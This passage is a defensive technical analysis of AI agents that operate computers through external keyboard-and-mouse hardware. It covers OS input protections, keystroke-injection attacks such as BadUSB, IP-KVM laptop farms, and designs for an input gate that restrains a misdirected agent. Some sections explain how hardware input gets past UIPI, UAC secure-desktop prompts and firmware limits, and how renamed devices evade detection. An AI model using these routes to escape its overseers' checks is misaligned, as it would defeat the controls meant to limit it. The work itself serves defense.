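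*Aiden* is a small board that captures a phone's screen and runs the agent itself. The phone detects the board only as a keyboard and a mouse. Aiden's developers stress that the phone needs no app, administrator access or debugging connection, and that the screen's contents never leave the board. They acknowledge they have not solved prompt injection. They have also had trouble confirming that an action worked, because a loading screen can look like success.

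Sipeed's NanoKVM Go is a more general product. According to It's FOSS, its owner can turn on a server that offers the keyboard, mouse and screen capture to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Whittaker adds that users can install operating systems through the device, control the target's power and search a history of what was on its screen. This history is stored locally, but it can hold far more of the target's information than an agent needs for one task.

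These designs differ in how far they separate the agent from the device that types:

| Design | Where the agent runs | How its requests reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| HIDAgent | On the control computer | Through a serial link to a separate program on the Pico |
| AgentKVM | On the control computer | Through a command-line tool and a USB device |
| Aiden | On the board that types | Through HID output on the same board |
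| NanoKVM Go | On a machine that can reach the device's server | Through the server, if the owner has turned it on |

Aiden's arrangement may protect the phone owner's privacy, but it makes the board a poor place to limit the agent, because an agent that gained control of the board would also control the keyboard and mouse output. HIDAgent is structured more like an input gate, because the program that types runs on its own processor.

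### What the developers want the hardware for

Most of these developers want to reach machines on which they can't or would rather not install software. It's FOSS suggests using the NanoKVM Go to help elderly parents with their computers. *HandsOn*'s developers, whose tool gives agents one set of controls for several kinds of KVM, point out that software such as VNC cannot reach firmware screens or a Mac's recovery mode. The CH9329 kit's developers list controlling machines without a network as one of its uses.

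A commenter on *NanoKVM-Go*, a product listing on hunted.space, says that a KVM still captures the picture when the system crashes, whereas an agent inside the operating system can no longer see anything. The commenter adds that the KVM has no access to the structured information that software can provide about buttons and text fields, so the model has to work everything out from the image. Another commenter asks what safeguards prevent accidents or misuse on systems that handle sensitive data.

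Bigham's security reason for separating the agent from the target is that the user may not trust the target computer. Someone using a borrowed machine, for example, might prefer to plug in their own agent rather than install it there. This separation protects the agent and its user from the target, but the same cables can also be used to restrain the agent, which requires protecting the target from it.

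There appears to be no published test of such a device as a restraint on an AI agent. Bigham tested whether agents could operate the targets, not whether the hardware could prevent harmful actions. A proper test would give the same agent the same tasks and planted instructions in two setups, one with ordinary software control of the target and one with an input gate that the agent cannot alter. It would have to count both harmful actions and completed tasks in each setup, because a gate that blocked all input would prevent any harm through the keyboard and mouse but also any useful work.

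## How operating systems treat keyboard and mouse input

An agent can send the same keystrokes through software on the target computer or through an external keyboard. Operating systems have rules for both, but they usually restrict software more. A program may need the user's permission to generate a key press and may be unable to type into some windows at all, while a keyboard often only has to be plugged in.

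### One key press on Windows

Suppose the expenses form is open on a Windows desktop and a USB keyboard reports that the A key is down. The report passes through several layers of software:

1. A transport driver takes the report from the USB connection and hands it to the HID class driver, which Microsoft keeps separate so that the software above it still works with new kinds of connection.
2. The keyboard drivers turn the report into a key event that no longer depends on the make of the keyboard.
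3. The window manager, the part of Windows that keeps track of open windows, receives the event as input from the user.
4. Windows delivers the event to the active window, and an "a" appears in the form.

Microsoft's *Configuration of keyboard and mouse class drivers* states that Windows supports several keyboards and mice at once but does not give programs independent access to each. An agent's USB keyboard and the owner's keyboard therefore type into the same window.

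A program can produce the same "a" by calling the Windows function SendInput. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010) calls this function a back door into the mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use to report the user's input. The program's key event joins the path at step 3, and the function does not control what happens to it afterwards.

### Where Windows separates programs from keyboards

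Windows marks the key events that programs generate. According to Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*, software that monitors the keyboard can test one flag to see whether a program injected an event. A second flag shows whether that program ran at a lower integrity level, a rank Windows uses to separate, for example, ordinary programs from those with administrator rights.

Marking input as injected does not block it. A payment program could use the marks to ignore injected clicks, but its developer would have to write that check. A separate label for the origin of an input message is less exact, because Microsoft applies "hardware" both to input from real devices and to input from programs with UIAccess, a special right intended for accessibility software. Input from an agent's USB keyboard gets the hardware label without any special right.

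Under User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI), a program may send input only to programs at its own integrity level or below, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. An agent running with ordinary rights can type into the expenses form but not into an administrator's command window beside it. When UIPI blocks the input, SendInput fails without indicating that UIPI was the cause. Microsoft's *User Account Control* documentation explains that programs with UIAccess are exempt and can send input to any window. UIPI compares the sending program with the receiving one, so it does not apply to input from a physical keyboard, which can reach both windows.

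Windows also protects the prompt that appears when a program needs administrator rights. By default, the prompt opens on the secure desktop, a separate screen where only trusted system processes can run. Microsoft says this prevents tricks such as malicious software hiding the real mouse pointer and drawing a false one away from it, so that the user clicks "Allow" while appearing to point at something else.

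The secure desktop keeps out other programs, but it has to accept keyboard and mouse input because the user answers the prompt that way. An agent can therefore answer it too, through its USB device. The prompt also appears on the monitor, so an agent that receives the video signal can read it.

### Permissions on a Mac

macOS lets programs observe, alter and add input events before they reach the application in use. Apple's *Quartz Event Services* gives the example of software for people with language impairments, which could check each typed word against a dictionary and read it aloud before passing it on. macOS also treats events from local hardware as a separate class. A program can have them held back for a short interval after it posts an event of its own.

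On macOS, three permissions control what programs may do with input. Quinn, a support engineer at Apple, explains them in the forum thread *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post*. PostEvent lets a program generate input, and ListenEvent lets it monitor input across the whole system. Accessibility covers much more, including examining the interfaces of other programs.

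The Mac's settings list both PostEvent and Accessibility under the heading "Accessibility", which Quinn calls a clear source of confusion. The developer who started the thread had written a clipboard program that needed to generate only one shortcut, Command-V, to paste text. Apple's reviewers rejected it twice for using accessibility features for something other than accessibility. A user who finds an AI agent under that heading can't tell from the heading alone whether the agent can only type or can also inspect other programs.

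A USB keyboard needs none of these permissions, but Mac laptops with Apple's own processors require the user to approve the device itself, according to Apple's *Allow USB and other accessories to connect to your Mac*. If the user refuses, the accessory can still draw power, but the Mac does not recognise it. By default, only new accessories need approval, though the user can require it for every connection or for none. The approval covers only the connection, and the user is not asked which programs the keyboard may type into.

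### Wayland and the remote-desktop portal

On Linux, the kernel makes each keyboard available as a device file. Many Linux desktops now use a display system called Wayland, in which a program called the compositor draws the windows. The compositor also reads the device files through a library, determines which window should receive each key press, and passes the event to that window's application.

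X, the display system that came before Wayland, had a feature called XTEST for generating input. XTEST gave no useful way to separate, distinguish or control that input, according to the introduction on Hyprland's code site to libei, a library for emulated input. Wayland's own protocol does not include emulated input.

The developers built libei to fill that gap. A program using it sends key events to the compositor, which adds them to the stream from real keyboards. *EI Protocol documentation* explains that the compositor can distinguish emulated events from real ones, so it can control which events a program may emulate and when. Applications cannot make this distinction, whereas on Windows the receiving program can check whether an event is marked as injected.

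An application can request this access through the remote-desktop portal, a standard interface described in Flatpak's *Remote Desktop*. The portal typically shows a dialog where the user chooses what to share: the keyboard, pointer, touchscreen and, if requested, the screen image. The application can send key presses only if the user grants keyboard access. The permission may end with the session, last while the application is running, or continue until the user revokes it.

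Linux programs can also bypass the portal through the kernel's *uinput module*, which lets a program create a virtual keyboard if it can write to a particular system file. The program chooses the keyboard's name and its vendor and product numbers, and the kernel's sample code also labels the connection as USB. The permissions on that file therefore determine whether software can pass itself off as hardware. According to *HandsOn*, a protection for core parts of the system on Macs blocks virtual keyboards made in software.

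### Who may inject input on phones

Android once let any app inject input, but only into its own windows. Pradhan's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission* describes a stricter rule, under which injecting input requires a permission given to the system and its command shell. A developer can still send test input from a connected computer through that shell.

Android's permission list, in a copy of the code kept by the e Foundation, has a similar entry for apps that create a virtual keyboard. Such a keyboard could send keys to any window, so Android limits the permission to apps that carry the system's own signature or have privileged status. The permission is described as not for third-party apps.

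Android apps can also verify that an event's data first came from the system, using a feature described in Android Developers' *VerifiedInputEvent*. This check detects events that another app has made up, but not an agent using a USB keyboard, because that keyboard's events do come through the system.

iOS is the most restrictive towards software. Bigham notes that programs on most platforms can simulate input, often through accessibility interfaces and usually with special permissions, but that iOS does not open its interfaces to third parties. An external keyboard and mouse still work on an iPhone, which is why HIDAgent could control one.

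### What changes when an agent moves to hardware

| System | What a program needs to generate input | What a USB keyboard needs |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Nothing extra for windows at its own level or below; UIAccess for those above | Normally nothing |
| macOS | The user's permission | The user's approval on recent laptops; normally nothing on other Macs |
| Linux with Wayland | Access from the compositor, usually through a dialog, or write access to the uinput file | Normally nothing |
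| Android | A permission reserved for the system and its shell, or an accessibility service that the user has turned on | Normally nothing |
| iOS | An interface that Apple does not open to other developers | Accessibility settings that the user turns on |

A security prompt is useful only if malicious programs cannot answer it, so the user needs a way to answer that programs cannot imitate. Operating systems use the physical keyboard and mouse for this, assuming that whoever is pressing the keys is the user. Malicious USB devices exploit this assumption.

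An agent that controls a USB keyboard can send input that the operating system reserves for the user. An agent running as an ordinary Windows program cannot type into an administrator's window or answer a prompt on the secure desktop. The same model can do both through a USB keyboard, with the same permissions on the target. Switching to the keyboard therefore removes a check that the input gate or the account would have to replace.

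Separate keyboard-and-mouse hardware makes less difference to an agent that already has broad software permissions. On a Mac, a user who lets an agent post input events has already lifted the main restriction on its typing. On Windows, an agent with UIAccess can already send input to windows at a higher integrity level than its own.

Moving an agent's input to separate hardware also removes some abilities. A program with UIAccess can read what the user types in any window, and a Mac program with the right permissions can monitor every keystroke and inspect other programs' interfaces. A USB keyboard can do neither, because it receives little from the computer beyond the state of the indicator lights. An agent in an input-only arrangement therefore learns what the owner types only if the text appears on the screen. It would not see a password typed into a masked field, though software that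 monitors the keyboard might record one.

### Before the operating system loads

All of the rules above depend on a running operating system. When a computer starts, its firmware runs first, and a user can usually open a settings screen before the operating system loads. On most modern PCs this firmware follows a standard called UEFI. Microsoft's *HID support package* provides a shared layer of firmware code that passes input from simple USB keyboards and mice to UEFI. An agent running as a program on the target cannot type at this stage, because the program has not started yet. KVM hardware can, and *HandsOn* reports that it also works on boot menus and disk-unlock screens.

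Firmware settings can affect which operating system loads. If the computer starts from another drive, the accounts and permissions that an administrator set up on the usual system do not apply. An agent that can restart the machine through its keyboard may therefore get past those limits. The owner can set a firmware password, and an encrypted disk remains unreadable without its key. Neither measure works if the agent knows the relevant password.

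### What still limits a hardware keyboard

A keyboard can type on a lock screen, but it cannot unlock the computer without the password or another accepted credential. On recent Mac laptops, Apple's accessory approval adds a second barrier. The user has to unlock a locked Mac before allowing a new device, and a Mac that has been locked for three or more days may also need to be unlocked before it accepts a device the user allowed earlier.

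A USB keyboard types into whatever session is on the screen, so an agent that uses one can work unattended only while that session is unlocked. Anyone who walks past can then use the session too. The separate agent sessions that Microsoft is testing in Windows avoid this problem.

The rights of the logged-in account still apply. On Windows, the account also determines how much protection the administrator prompt gives. Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts* explains that even administrators' programs normally run with a standard user's rights, and a program gets full rights only when an administrator approves. Actions that need approval include installing a device driver, changing a user's account type and configuring remote access. If the agent is working in an administrator's account and Windows asks only for consent, the agent can give it with a click.

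A standard account is much safer because Windows responds to a request for administrator rights by either asking for an administrator's credentials or refusing outright. Microsoft reports that most organisations whose staff use standard accounts set Windows to refuse. The agent cannot get past a refusal, and it can answer a request for credentials only if it has them. The difference between standard and administrator accounts is greater if someone has turned the prompts off. At the lowest notification level described in Microsoft's *UAC Architecture*, Windows automatically approves every administrator's request and denies every standard user's.

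The organisation that owns a computer can also restrict which devices the computer accepts. Apple lets administrators control the accessory setting on the laptops they supervise. Such a policy can block an agent's device completely, but it doesn't restrict the keystrokes sent by a device it allows.

Bigham argues that HIDAgent does not directly subvert existing protections, which is correct for passwords and account rights. Bigham also cites the approval that Macs require for new input devices, but Apple describes this only for certain laptops. The argument is also weaker for protections like UIPI and the secure desktop, which restrict programs on the assumption that a person is at the keyboard, because they no longer restrain the agent even though HIDAgent does not break them.

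A ban on installing software on the locked-down school laptops that concern Bigham would not stop a student from using an AI agent against the school's policy, because the agent runs on another machine. The school would have to control which input devices the laptops accept, while still allowing the ordinary keyboards that some students need.

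## What attacks through false keyboards have shown

Keystroke injection means sending a computer machine-generated keystrokes that it accepts as a user's typing. Security researchers have studied it as an attack for more than a decade. An AI agent's separate keyboard works the same way, so their research is also evidence of how well software on the receiving computer can notice, identify or restrict whatever is typing.

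### From a testing tool to reprogrammed firmware

The best-known injection tool, the USB Rubber Ducky, looks like a flash drive. When someone plugs it in, it registers as a keyboard and types a script its owner wrote in advance. Its makers sell it for testing an organisation's defences, but criminals use such devices too. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) describes how the criminal group FIN7 mailed malicious USB devices to employees of transport, insurance and defence organisations. The devices registered as keyboards and typed commands that installed malware, giving the group access that it later used in ransomware attacks.

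A research project called BadUSB showed that an attacker could turn an ordinary flash drive into a keyboard, without needing a purpose-built device. Security Research Labs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users* (2014) explains that very common USB controller chips, including those in flash drives, had no protection against reprogramming. According to Black Hat's *BadUSB* (2014), the abstract of a conference talk on the work, the researchers demonstrated a complete takeover of a computer and a USB virus that copies itself. Malware scanners could not read the firmware on a USB device, and reinstalling the computer's operating system did not change that firmware.

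A scripted device types without any view of the screen, so it cannot detect whether the right window has opened. *BAD USB-C* (2021) removed this limitation by adding video capture to the false keyboard, with a mode for full control of the computer. HIDAgent uses roughly the same equipment for the opposite purpose.

*SoK*, a 2018 review of USB security by Tian, Scaife and colleagues, sorted the known attacks by where they operate, from tricking people into plugging something in down to electrical signals on the cable. All of them abused what the reviewers call trust by default, meaning that the computer accepts a device's description of itself. In 2014 USB-IF had told consumers to make sure their devices came from a trusted source, but the reviewers objected that consumers cannot establish a device's identity or origin. They found no complete defence.

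Security teams now classify these attacks by what the input does as well as by the hardware. MITRE's *Input Injection* (2025), an entry in the widely used ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers simulated keystrokes from both physical devices and programs. Remote access hardware has a separate entry. Against input injection, MITRE recommends limiting USB devices and restricting the scripting tools that typed commands often rely on. To detect it, MITRE advises looking for a new keyboard followed by rapid input and scripts that start without ordinary user activity. An agent that fills in an expenses form at a moderate pace would show few of these signs, since it starts no scripts and uses a program the employee uses every day.

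### Checking what the device is

The simplest defence is an allow-list of approved devices, which the computer checks when someone plugs in a device. The list usually relies on identifying numbers that the device supplies, and Tian and colleagues point out that an attacker who can reprogram a device can change these numbers to match those of an approved one. Blocking whole classes of device works better against a flash drive with a hidden keyboard, but few organisations can block keyboards altogether.

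When a new device connects, GoodUSB, a modified version of Linux, shows the user the device's description of itself and asks what kind of device it is. It then loads only the drivers that such a device needs. Tian, Bates and Butler, in *Defending Against Malicious USB Firmware with GoodUSB* (2015), reasoned that a person who has just plugged in a flash drive knows that it isn't a keyboard. When they registered a Rubber Ducky as storage, it still worked as storage but could not type. On a later connection they reported it as suspicious, and GoodUSB diverted it to an isolated virtual machine that recorded the keystrokes the device tried to send.

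GoodUSB added about 7 milliseconds, or 5.2%, to the time a headset took to connect. It is less certain how well people would answer its prompt, because the researchers did not run a user study. GoodUSB also shows a picture that the user chose for each known device. The researchers acknowledge that similar pictures had been of limited use on banking websites, but they expected trained employees to do better.

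Even a correct answer to GoodUSB's prompt does not protect against a device that the user believes is a keyboard. According to the 2018 review, GoodUSB cannot stop a device from misusing the driver it legitimately needs. The same limit applies to an agent's input device, because its owner would truthfully answer "keyboard" and the device could then type anything.

Cryptographic authentication would make a device's identity harder to fake, but it has a similar gap. Tian and colleagues checked the first version of the USB Type-C authentication protocol with a formal verification tool and found that a device running altered firmware could pass as genuine. The protocol met its goals only when they assumed that the firmware was trustworthy, for example because the device checks the manufacturer's signature before accepting new firmware. A device's certificate also did not record whether the product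 was supposed to be a keyboard, a storage device or a charging cable.

### Checking what the device sends

Some defences keep checking after the device has connected. *Making USB Great Again with USBFILTER* (Tian, Scaife and colleagues, 2016) describes a USB firewall inside the Linux kernel. It checks each USB packet against an administrator's rules, which can refer to the device, the physical port, the type of packet and the program communicating with the device. One rule in the tests let only a particular user's copy of Skype receive pictures from a webcam.

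The researchers tested the filter against false keyboards by approving the machine's existing keyboard and mouse, each on its current port, and blocking input from everything else. A Rubber Ducky then had no effect. To get past these rules, an attacker would have to unplug an approved device, use the same port and copy the device's identity. The filter took an average of 2.6 microseconds per packet with 20 rules and 9.7 with 100, far too little for a typist to notice. The 2018 review rated packet filtering the most powerful of the defences it compared.

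USBFILTER's design follows Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. Every packet must pass through it, and nothing can switch it off while the operating system is intact. It only partly meets the third condition, verifiability. A logic program checks new rules for conflicts with existing ones, but the researchers considered it impractical to prove the kernel code correct. They also left authenticating individual devices to future work. The rules they tested against false keyboards approve a keyboard as a whole, so they do not distinguish a harmless sentence from a harmful command typed on it.

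Another approach is to look for typing that no human could produce. Early detectors flagged very fast or very regular keystrokes, but an attacker can avoid these by slowing down or varying the delays. Lotto and colleagues tested whether more detailed timing measurements would work better. They measured only how long each key stays down and how long passes before the next one, so their detector works without data on which keys a person pressed.

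In one study, researchers took 18,816 recorded typing sessions and used 12 methods to generate versions with the same keys but artificial timing. They then scored how well detectors could tell the recorded sessions from the generated ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on a mixture of methods scored above 0.9 against nine of the 12, and 0.887, 0.714 and 0.712 against the other three. The two methods that were hardest to detect were fairly simple, while the neural networks were easier to catch. A detector trained on one kind of artificial typing often failed on another, so a good result against known tools is weak evidence that a detector will catch a new one.

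The detector's performance levelled off at about 70 to 100 keystrokes, and a short command may be complete before then. The experiment was also entirely offline. The researchers did not send the artificial typing through real USB hardware or measure how often the detector would raise false alarms in everyday work.

An AI agent's owner usually knows already that a machine is typing, so detecting this from keystroke timing would be of little use to them. The owner wants to know whether the agent should be typing that particular text. A timing detector would be more useful to an organisation looking for undeclared agents, though an agent that mostly clicks would produce few keystrokes to measure.

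### Isolating the USB hardware

Qubes OS is a desktop operating system that isolates activities in virtual machines called qubes. One privileged qube, dom0, controls all the others. Qubes OS's *USB qubes* describes how a separate qube can control the USB hardware, so that a malicious device connects to that qube instead of dom0. If the device attacks a driver, the damage should stay inside that qube.

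Keyboards are the difficult case because the user needs one to control dom0. According to Qubes OS's *Device handling security*, a qube that handles the keyboard and mouse effectively controls the whole system. It can also record everything the user types, including the password that unlocks the screen. The documentation therefore suggests requiring a second factor, such as a hardware token, to unlock the screen, and using a keyboard with the older PS/2 connector instead of USB.

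Qubes can ask for confirmation each time a USB keyboard connects. But users can't log in or unlock the screen with a keyboard that hasn't been confirmed yet, so people who have only a USB keyboard can't use this option for those tasks. Isolation protects the system well from a device that shouldn't be able to type, but it can't remove that ability from a keyboard the user relies on.

### Remote workers behind IP-KVMs

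The closest field evidence on agents behind separate hardware comes from North Korean workers who have used false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Some of them operated their company laptops through IP-KVMs. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an accomplice in the United States typically receives the laptop and keeps it with other laptops in a "laptop farm". The worker connects from abroad, often from China or Russia, and appears to be working from the accomplice's address.

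Many of these workers use ordinary remote-desktop software, which a company can look for on its laptops. Others use IP-KVMs such as TinyPilot or PiKVM. Unit 42 writes that this approach can "bypass many software security measures and leave few traces". Its account draws on public information, including US Department of Justice reports, and gives no figures for how often the devices escape notice. In an example risk assessment for employers, Unit 42 rates remote-desktop software as more likely in such a case than an IP-KVM.

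In June 2025, a suspicious candidate applied for a job at Nisos, an investigations company. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* describes how the company played along and posted a specially configured laptop to the address the candidate gave. It ended up in a laptop farm, where its camera showed what looked like a closet full of devices. Nisos counted about 40 devices on the network, 20 of them part of the farm, and found that the operators controlled the laptops through PiKVMs. Its suspicions had begun with a résumé that repeated the job advertisement and a candidate who seemed to be reading out answers from an AI system, and the typing played no part in them.

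A case from 2026 is better evidence of what software on a laptop can record. Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT* describes an investigation by the security company Huntress at a financial services firm. Someone had connected a PiKVM to a new employee's laptop within hours of its arrival at a home address. Windows logs showed that the laptop moved from the IT provider's network to a travel router, then to a home Wi-Fi network and then to a wired connection. The laptop also had a video capture card registered as a webcam, so that its user could feed other video into a Zoom call.

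The employee refused to show the room and was reluctant to appear on camera. Huntress called the person's identity "questionable", so the link to North Korea is only suspected. Security Affairs' *North Korea-linked IT Workers Are Getting Hired Inside Western Companies* reports that Huntress now advises companies to search Windows logs for PiKVMs and this type of capture card, especially when both appear on the same computer.

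The laptop's software recorded that a device had connected and where the laptop had been. The published accounts do not describe any software that recognised from the input itself that someone other than the employee was typing. Investigators worked that out from networks, documents, video calls and attached devices. According to Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, some of the employers already had suspicions when they asked for help, although Huntress found one case itself by searching for signs of such workers. Because these are all cases that somebody caught, they do not show how many others went unnoticed. The companies reporting them also sell investigation or detection services.

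### Finding an IP-KVM by its identifiers

An IP-KVM connects to a computer both as a keyboard and mouse and as a monitor, and it has to identify itself on each connection. In *Detecting IP KVMs*, published by the security training organisation SANS, Ullrich (2026) checked what two common models revealed when connected to Linux computers. Monitors identify themselves through a block of data called EDID, which mainly lists the resolutions they support but also names the manufacturer.

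| Device | What the USB connection showed | What the monitor data showed |
|---|---|---|
| NanoKVM | The maker's and product's names | A generic model name, with the vendor code VCS |
| PiKVM | A generic Linux device name that appeared to belong to it | The name PiKVM V3 |

With its default settings, each device was identifiable by name on at least one of the two connections. A company could search for these names across all its computers. Ullrich notes that many security products already monitor USB devices but knows of none that check monitor data. Such a check would suit offices, which tend to buy only a few types of monitor. Employees at home connect whatever they own, so an unfamiliar name there is weaker evidence of such a device.

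The main weakness is that the owner of an IP-KVM can change the names. PiKVM provides a settings file for this, partly because some computers work better with different monitor data. Ullrich remarks that an attacker may only need to read the manual to do it. Failing to find a match therefore proves very little, although a match is good evidence that an IP-KVM is present. Ullrich also wanted to do more testing before relying on the PiKVM's USB name.

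### Consequences for restraining an agent

The remote workers' arrangement resembled the one in the expenses example. If an agent took the worker's place, the laptop would receive the same kinds of signals, and the laptop's permissions would still apply. None of these reports describes a worker using an IP-KVM to open files that the employee's account could not open. But nothing in the typing would show that the agent should have narrower permissions than the employee.

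On an ordinary computer, only the keyboard-and-mouse device or something outside the computer can restrict the agent without also restricting its owner. The device can identify the agent's input because it carries no other input. Outside the computer, the restriction could be, for example, a firewall or a rule in the expenses system that a second person must approve each claim. The remote-worker cases fit this pattern, since much of the evidence that exposed the workers came from outside their laptops.

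Among the defences researchers have built, USBFILTER can tell two keyboards apart by their ports, and GoodUSB can restrict individual keys. Some headsets need a keyboard driver for their volume buttons, so Tian and colleagues wrote a limited driver that accepts only volume up, volume down and mute. A modified Linux system could use the same methods to accept fewer keys from an agent's keyboard than from its owner's.

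Such a filter would work only as long as the operating system stayed intact, and the agent would be typing into that same system. In an administrator's account, the agent might need only a few commands to switch the filter off. A separate device could apply the three-key rule without depending on the target's operating system, and it would work with any target that accepts a keyboard.

Defenders against BadUSB have to guess what an unknown device is, but an agent's owner chooses the device, knows which port it uses and has no reason to disguise it. Most of this research could not assume these advantages, which make allow-lists and port rules more useful. They do not restrict what the agent types through the approved device, but they can block any other keyboard connected to the target, so that the agent has no second way to type.

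## What a device between agent and computer can enforce

A device that carries only input, and that the agent cannot alter, can enforce several limits without any information about the task. It can present itself to the target computer as only a keyboard and mouse, block certain keys, restrict clicks to part of the screen, cap the speed of input and record everything it passes on.

### Limits that need no view of the screen

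If the gate's program contains USB descriptors for only one keyboard and one mouse, no request from the agent can add a drive or a network adapter. This limit is easy to verify because it depends on a short, fixed part of the program. The other limits depend on this one. For example, a cap on typing speed would achieve little on a KVM with a virtual drive, since the agent could transfer a large file without typing it.

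Blocking keys is nearly as simple. For example, the gate can reject any combination that includes the Windows or Command key. In Bigham's toolkit, the command for opening a program presses that key with the space bar, types the program's name and presses Enter. The gate would have to reject the whole request, because if it removed only the blocked key, the remaining keystrokes would type the program's name into the expenses form.

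The agent could still look for the program's icon and click it. Desktop functions often have both a shortcut and a menu entry, so a list of forbidden keys may only slow an agent down. A list of permitted keys is much stricter. If the agent only has to enter amounts, the gate can pass just the digits, the decimal point and Tab, so the agent cannot type words.

To limit where the agent clicks, the gate must determine where each click will land. With an absolute pointer, it only has to compare the pointer's coordinates with the allowed range. On AgentKVM's scale of 0 to 4096, for example, it could confine clicks to the left half of the display by refusing any horizontal position above 2048. With a relative pointer, it would have to track every movement to work out the pointer's position.

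In the expenses example, the permitted area could include the form's boxes but not the submit button, so that the agent prepares the claim and a person submits it. User account permissions usually cannot separate these two steps. But the gate's rule applies to a part of the display, whatever is shown there, so a button may end up in the permitted area if the page scrolls or another window opens.

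An agent can also activate a button from the keyboard, without the pointer. Tab moves from one box to the next, and Enter often submits a form. The gate would have to block both keys and the scroll wheel, so the agent would have to click into each box instead. These restrictions suit a machine that shows one program full screen in a fixed layout, but they would break easily on an ordinary desktop.

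A log is complete if the gate records each event before passing it on and stops passing events on when its storage is full. Storage should rarely be a problem, since ten key presses a second produce 20 reports of eight bytes each, or about 14 megabytes for a day of continuous typing, plus timestamps. The log should also include refused requests, which may be an early sign that something has misdirected the agent. Keys and coordinates are hard to interpret on their own, so an investigator would also need screenshots like those in HIDAgent's log.

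### What a rate limit restrains

Suppose the gate passes at most r key presses a second, each chosen from N possibilities, and sends them at fixed times. One choice among N possibilities carries at most log₂(N) bits of information. The agent can therefore send the target at most

r × log₂(N) bits per second.

A key press with 100 possibilities can carry 6.64 bits, so 10 presses a second can carry about 66 bits per second. Over a day, that comes to 5.7 million bits, or roughly 0.7 megabytes.

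N has to include every key combination the gate allows, so a capital and a small letter count separately. An agent that controlled the timing of its keystrokes could also send information through the length of its pauses. The gate can prevent this by releasing keys only at fixed intervals and counting "no key" as one of the possibilities.

The limit must also count key presses, not commands. HIDAgent pauses between commands, but a single command can type a whole string.

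Clicks need their own allowance because one click can carry more information than three key presses. If both axes run from 0 to 4096, a click selects one of about 16.8 million points, which can carry 24 bits. Rounding clicks to a grid of 100 by 100 positions would reduce this to about 13 bits. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, each cell would be about 19 pixels wide and 11 high, which is fine enough for many buttons. Both bit counts are upper limits, since an ordinary form records which button someone clicked but not the exact point.

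A rate limit restrains bulk transfer but not short harmful actions. At 0.7 megabytes a day, an agent would need two weeks to type out a 10-megabyte file, but it could type a 100-character command in 10 seconds and confirm a payment with one click. A short command can also start a program that runs at the target's full speed. Slowing the agent to one key a second would make ordinary work very slow and still let it type the 100-character command in under two minutes.

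Bits per second are also a poor measure of what the agent can do. A gate that passes only the 12 keys needed to type amounts still allows about 36 bits per second, more than half the original rate, but it prevents the agent from typing any command that contains a letter.

The calculation covers only information going to the target. In the other direction, a single uncompressed screenshot at HIDAgent's resolution is about 6.2 megabytes. The agent would need more than eight days to type that much data.

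Research on spam gives some evidence of how well a rate limit works against bulk abuse. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) describes a defense against malware that sends messages from a person's computer. A small program isolated from the operating system monitors the keyboard and mouse. It signs an email only if either was used recently, and signs at most one email a second. Mail servers can then filter unsigned messages more strictly.

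The researchers combined a month of activity records from 328 Intel users with collections of spam and legitimate email. They assumed that the malware would wait for real activity and claim as many signatures as it could. Even so, the amount of spam that got past the filter fell by more than 92%, and the filter blocked no legitimate email.

The result comes from a simulation, and both the stricter filtering and the limit on signatures contributed to it. Spam also suits this approach because a spammer needs to send huge numbers of messages, whereas a single fraudulent expense claim can do its full damage however slowly it is submitted.

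### Where the meaning of a click is missing

Suppose the gate receives a request for a left click at horizontal position 3000 and vertical position 3500. The click discards an expense claim if the screen shows a Cancel button there, and submits it if the screen shows a Send button, but the HID report is the same in both cases. Typing is ambiguous in the same way. The digits 2000 could be an amount, a year or part of a telephone number, depending on which box is active.

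Software can enforce a permission where the object is identified by name. A file permission can block the payroll records and allow the expenses folder. An email server can check the recipient's address, and the expenses system can check the amount. An input gate may never receive this information, because the agent can open a file by clicking its icon or choose a recipient from a menu.

*Gyrus* (Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone sending a friend $2 through PayPal. The click shows that the person wants to transfer money, but not how much or to whom. Malware could use the same click to send $2,000 to a stranger. Detecting the change requires checking the amount and recipient as well as the click.

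### Checks built to protect a trusted person

Several research systems combine input with other evidence in this way, but they protect a trusted person who is typing on a computer that malware controls. An input gate has to protect the computer from whatever is typing, so some of their techniques still work and others no longer serve a purpose.

Not-a-Bot treats recent activity on a physical keyboard or mouse as evidence of a person. This timing rule does not work for an agent, because the agent's USB device would produce the same activity. Gummadi and colleagues explicitly assumed that users would not build custom input hardware to defeat the system on their own machines. Someone who connects an agent through a USB keyboard has done something very similar, though for a different reason.

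More usefully, each signature in the design covers the full content of one message, so malware cannot attach it to a different message. The same method could tie a person's approval to a particular expense claim.

The researchers also considered comparing each message with the user's recent keystrokes. They abandoned the idea because people switch windows, delete text and overwrite it, and handling this would have made the program much more complex. A gate could require its agent to type more simply, but it would still need to determine which text box received each keystroke.

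Gyrus avoids this problem by using the text on the screen. The user's applications run in a Windows virtual machine, and Gyrus is designed on the assumption that this machine may be completely compromised. A component inside the machine reads the text boxes through Windows' accessibility functions. A trusted program outside it then draws the same text over the boxes, so the user sees the trusted copy and can correct any errors. When the user clicks Send, Gyrus stores the displayed text, and a network proxy releases the message only if its content matches the stored text.

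Jang and colleagues tested Gyrus with three existing malware programs and with malicious code inserted into Gmail, Facebook and PayPal pages. Gyrus blocked every attack and let the user's own messages through. On average, it added 39 milliseconds to typing and 43 milliseconds to a click, and a test web page took 6% longer to load.

These results do not show that Gyrus would stop a misdirected agent, because the system depends on a person noticing and correcting wrong text. If an agent follows a planted instruction to pay $2,000, it types that amount and the screen shows it. The outgoing request matches the screen, so Gyrus would not block the payment.

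The proxy could still be useful with different rules. For each application, someone specifies which button sends the message, which boxes hold its content and where that content appears in the network request. For PayPal, the rule identifies the recipient and the amount. The proxy could check these against a spending limit and a list of approved recipients, rather than against the text on the screen. This would work equally well without a separate keyboard, because the proxy would do the check on the network connection.

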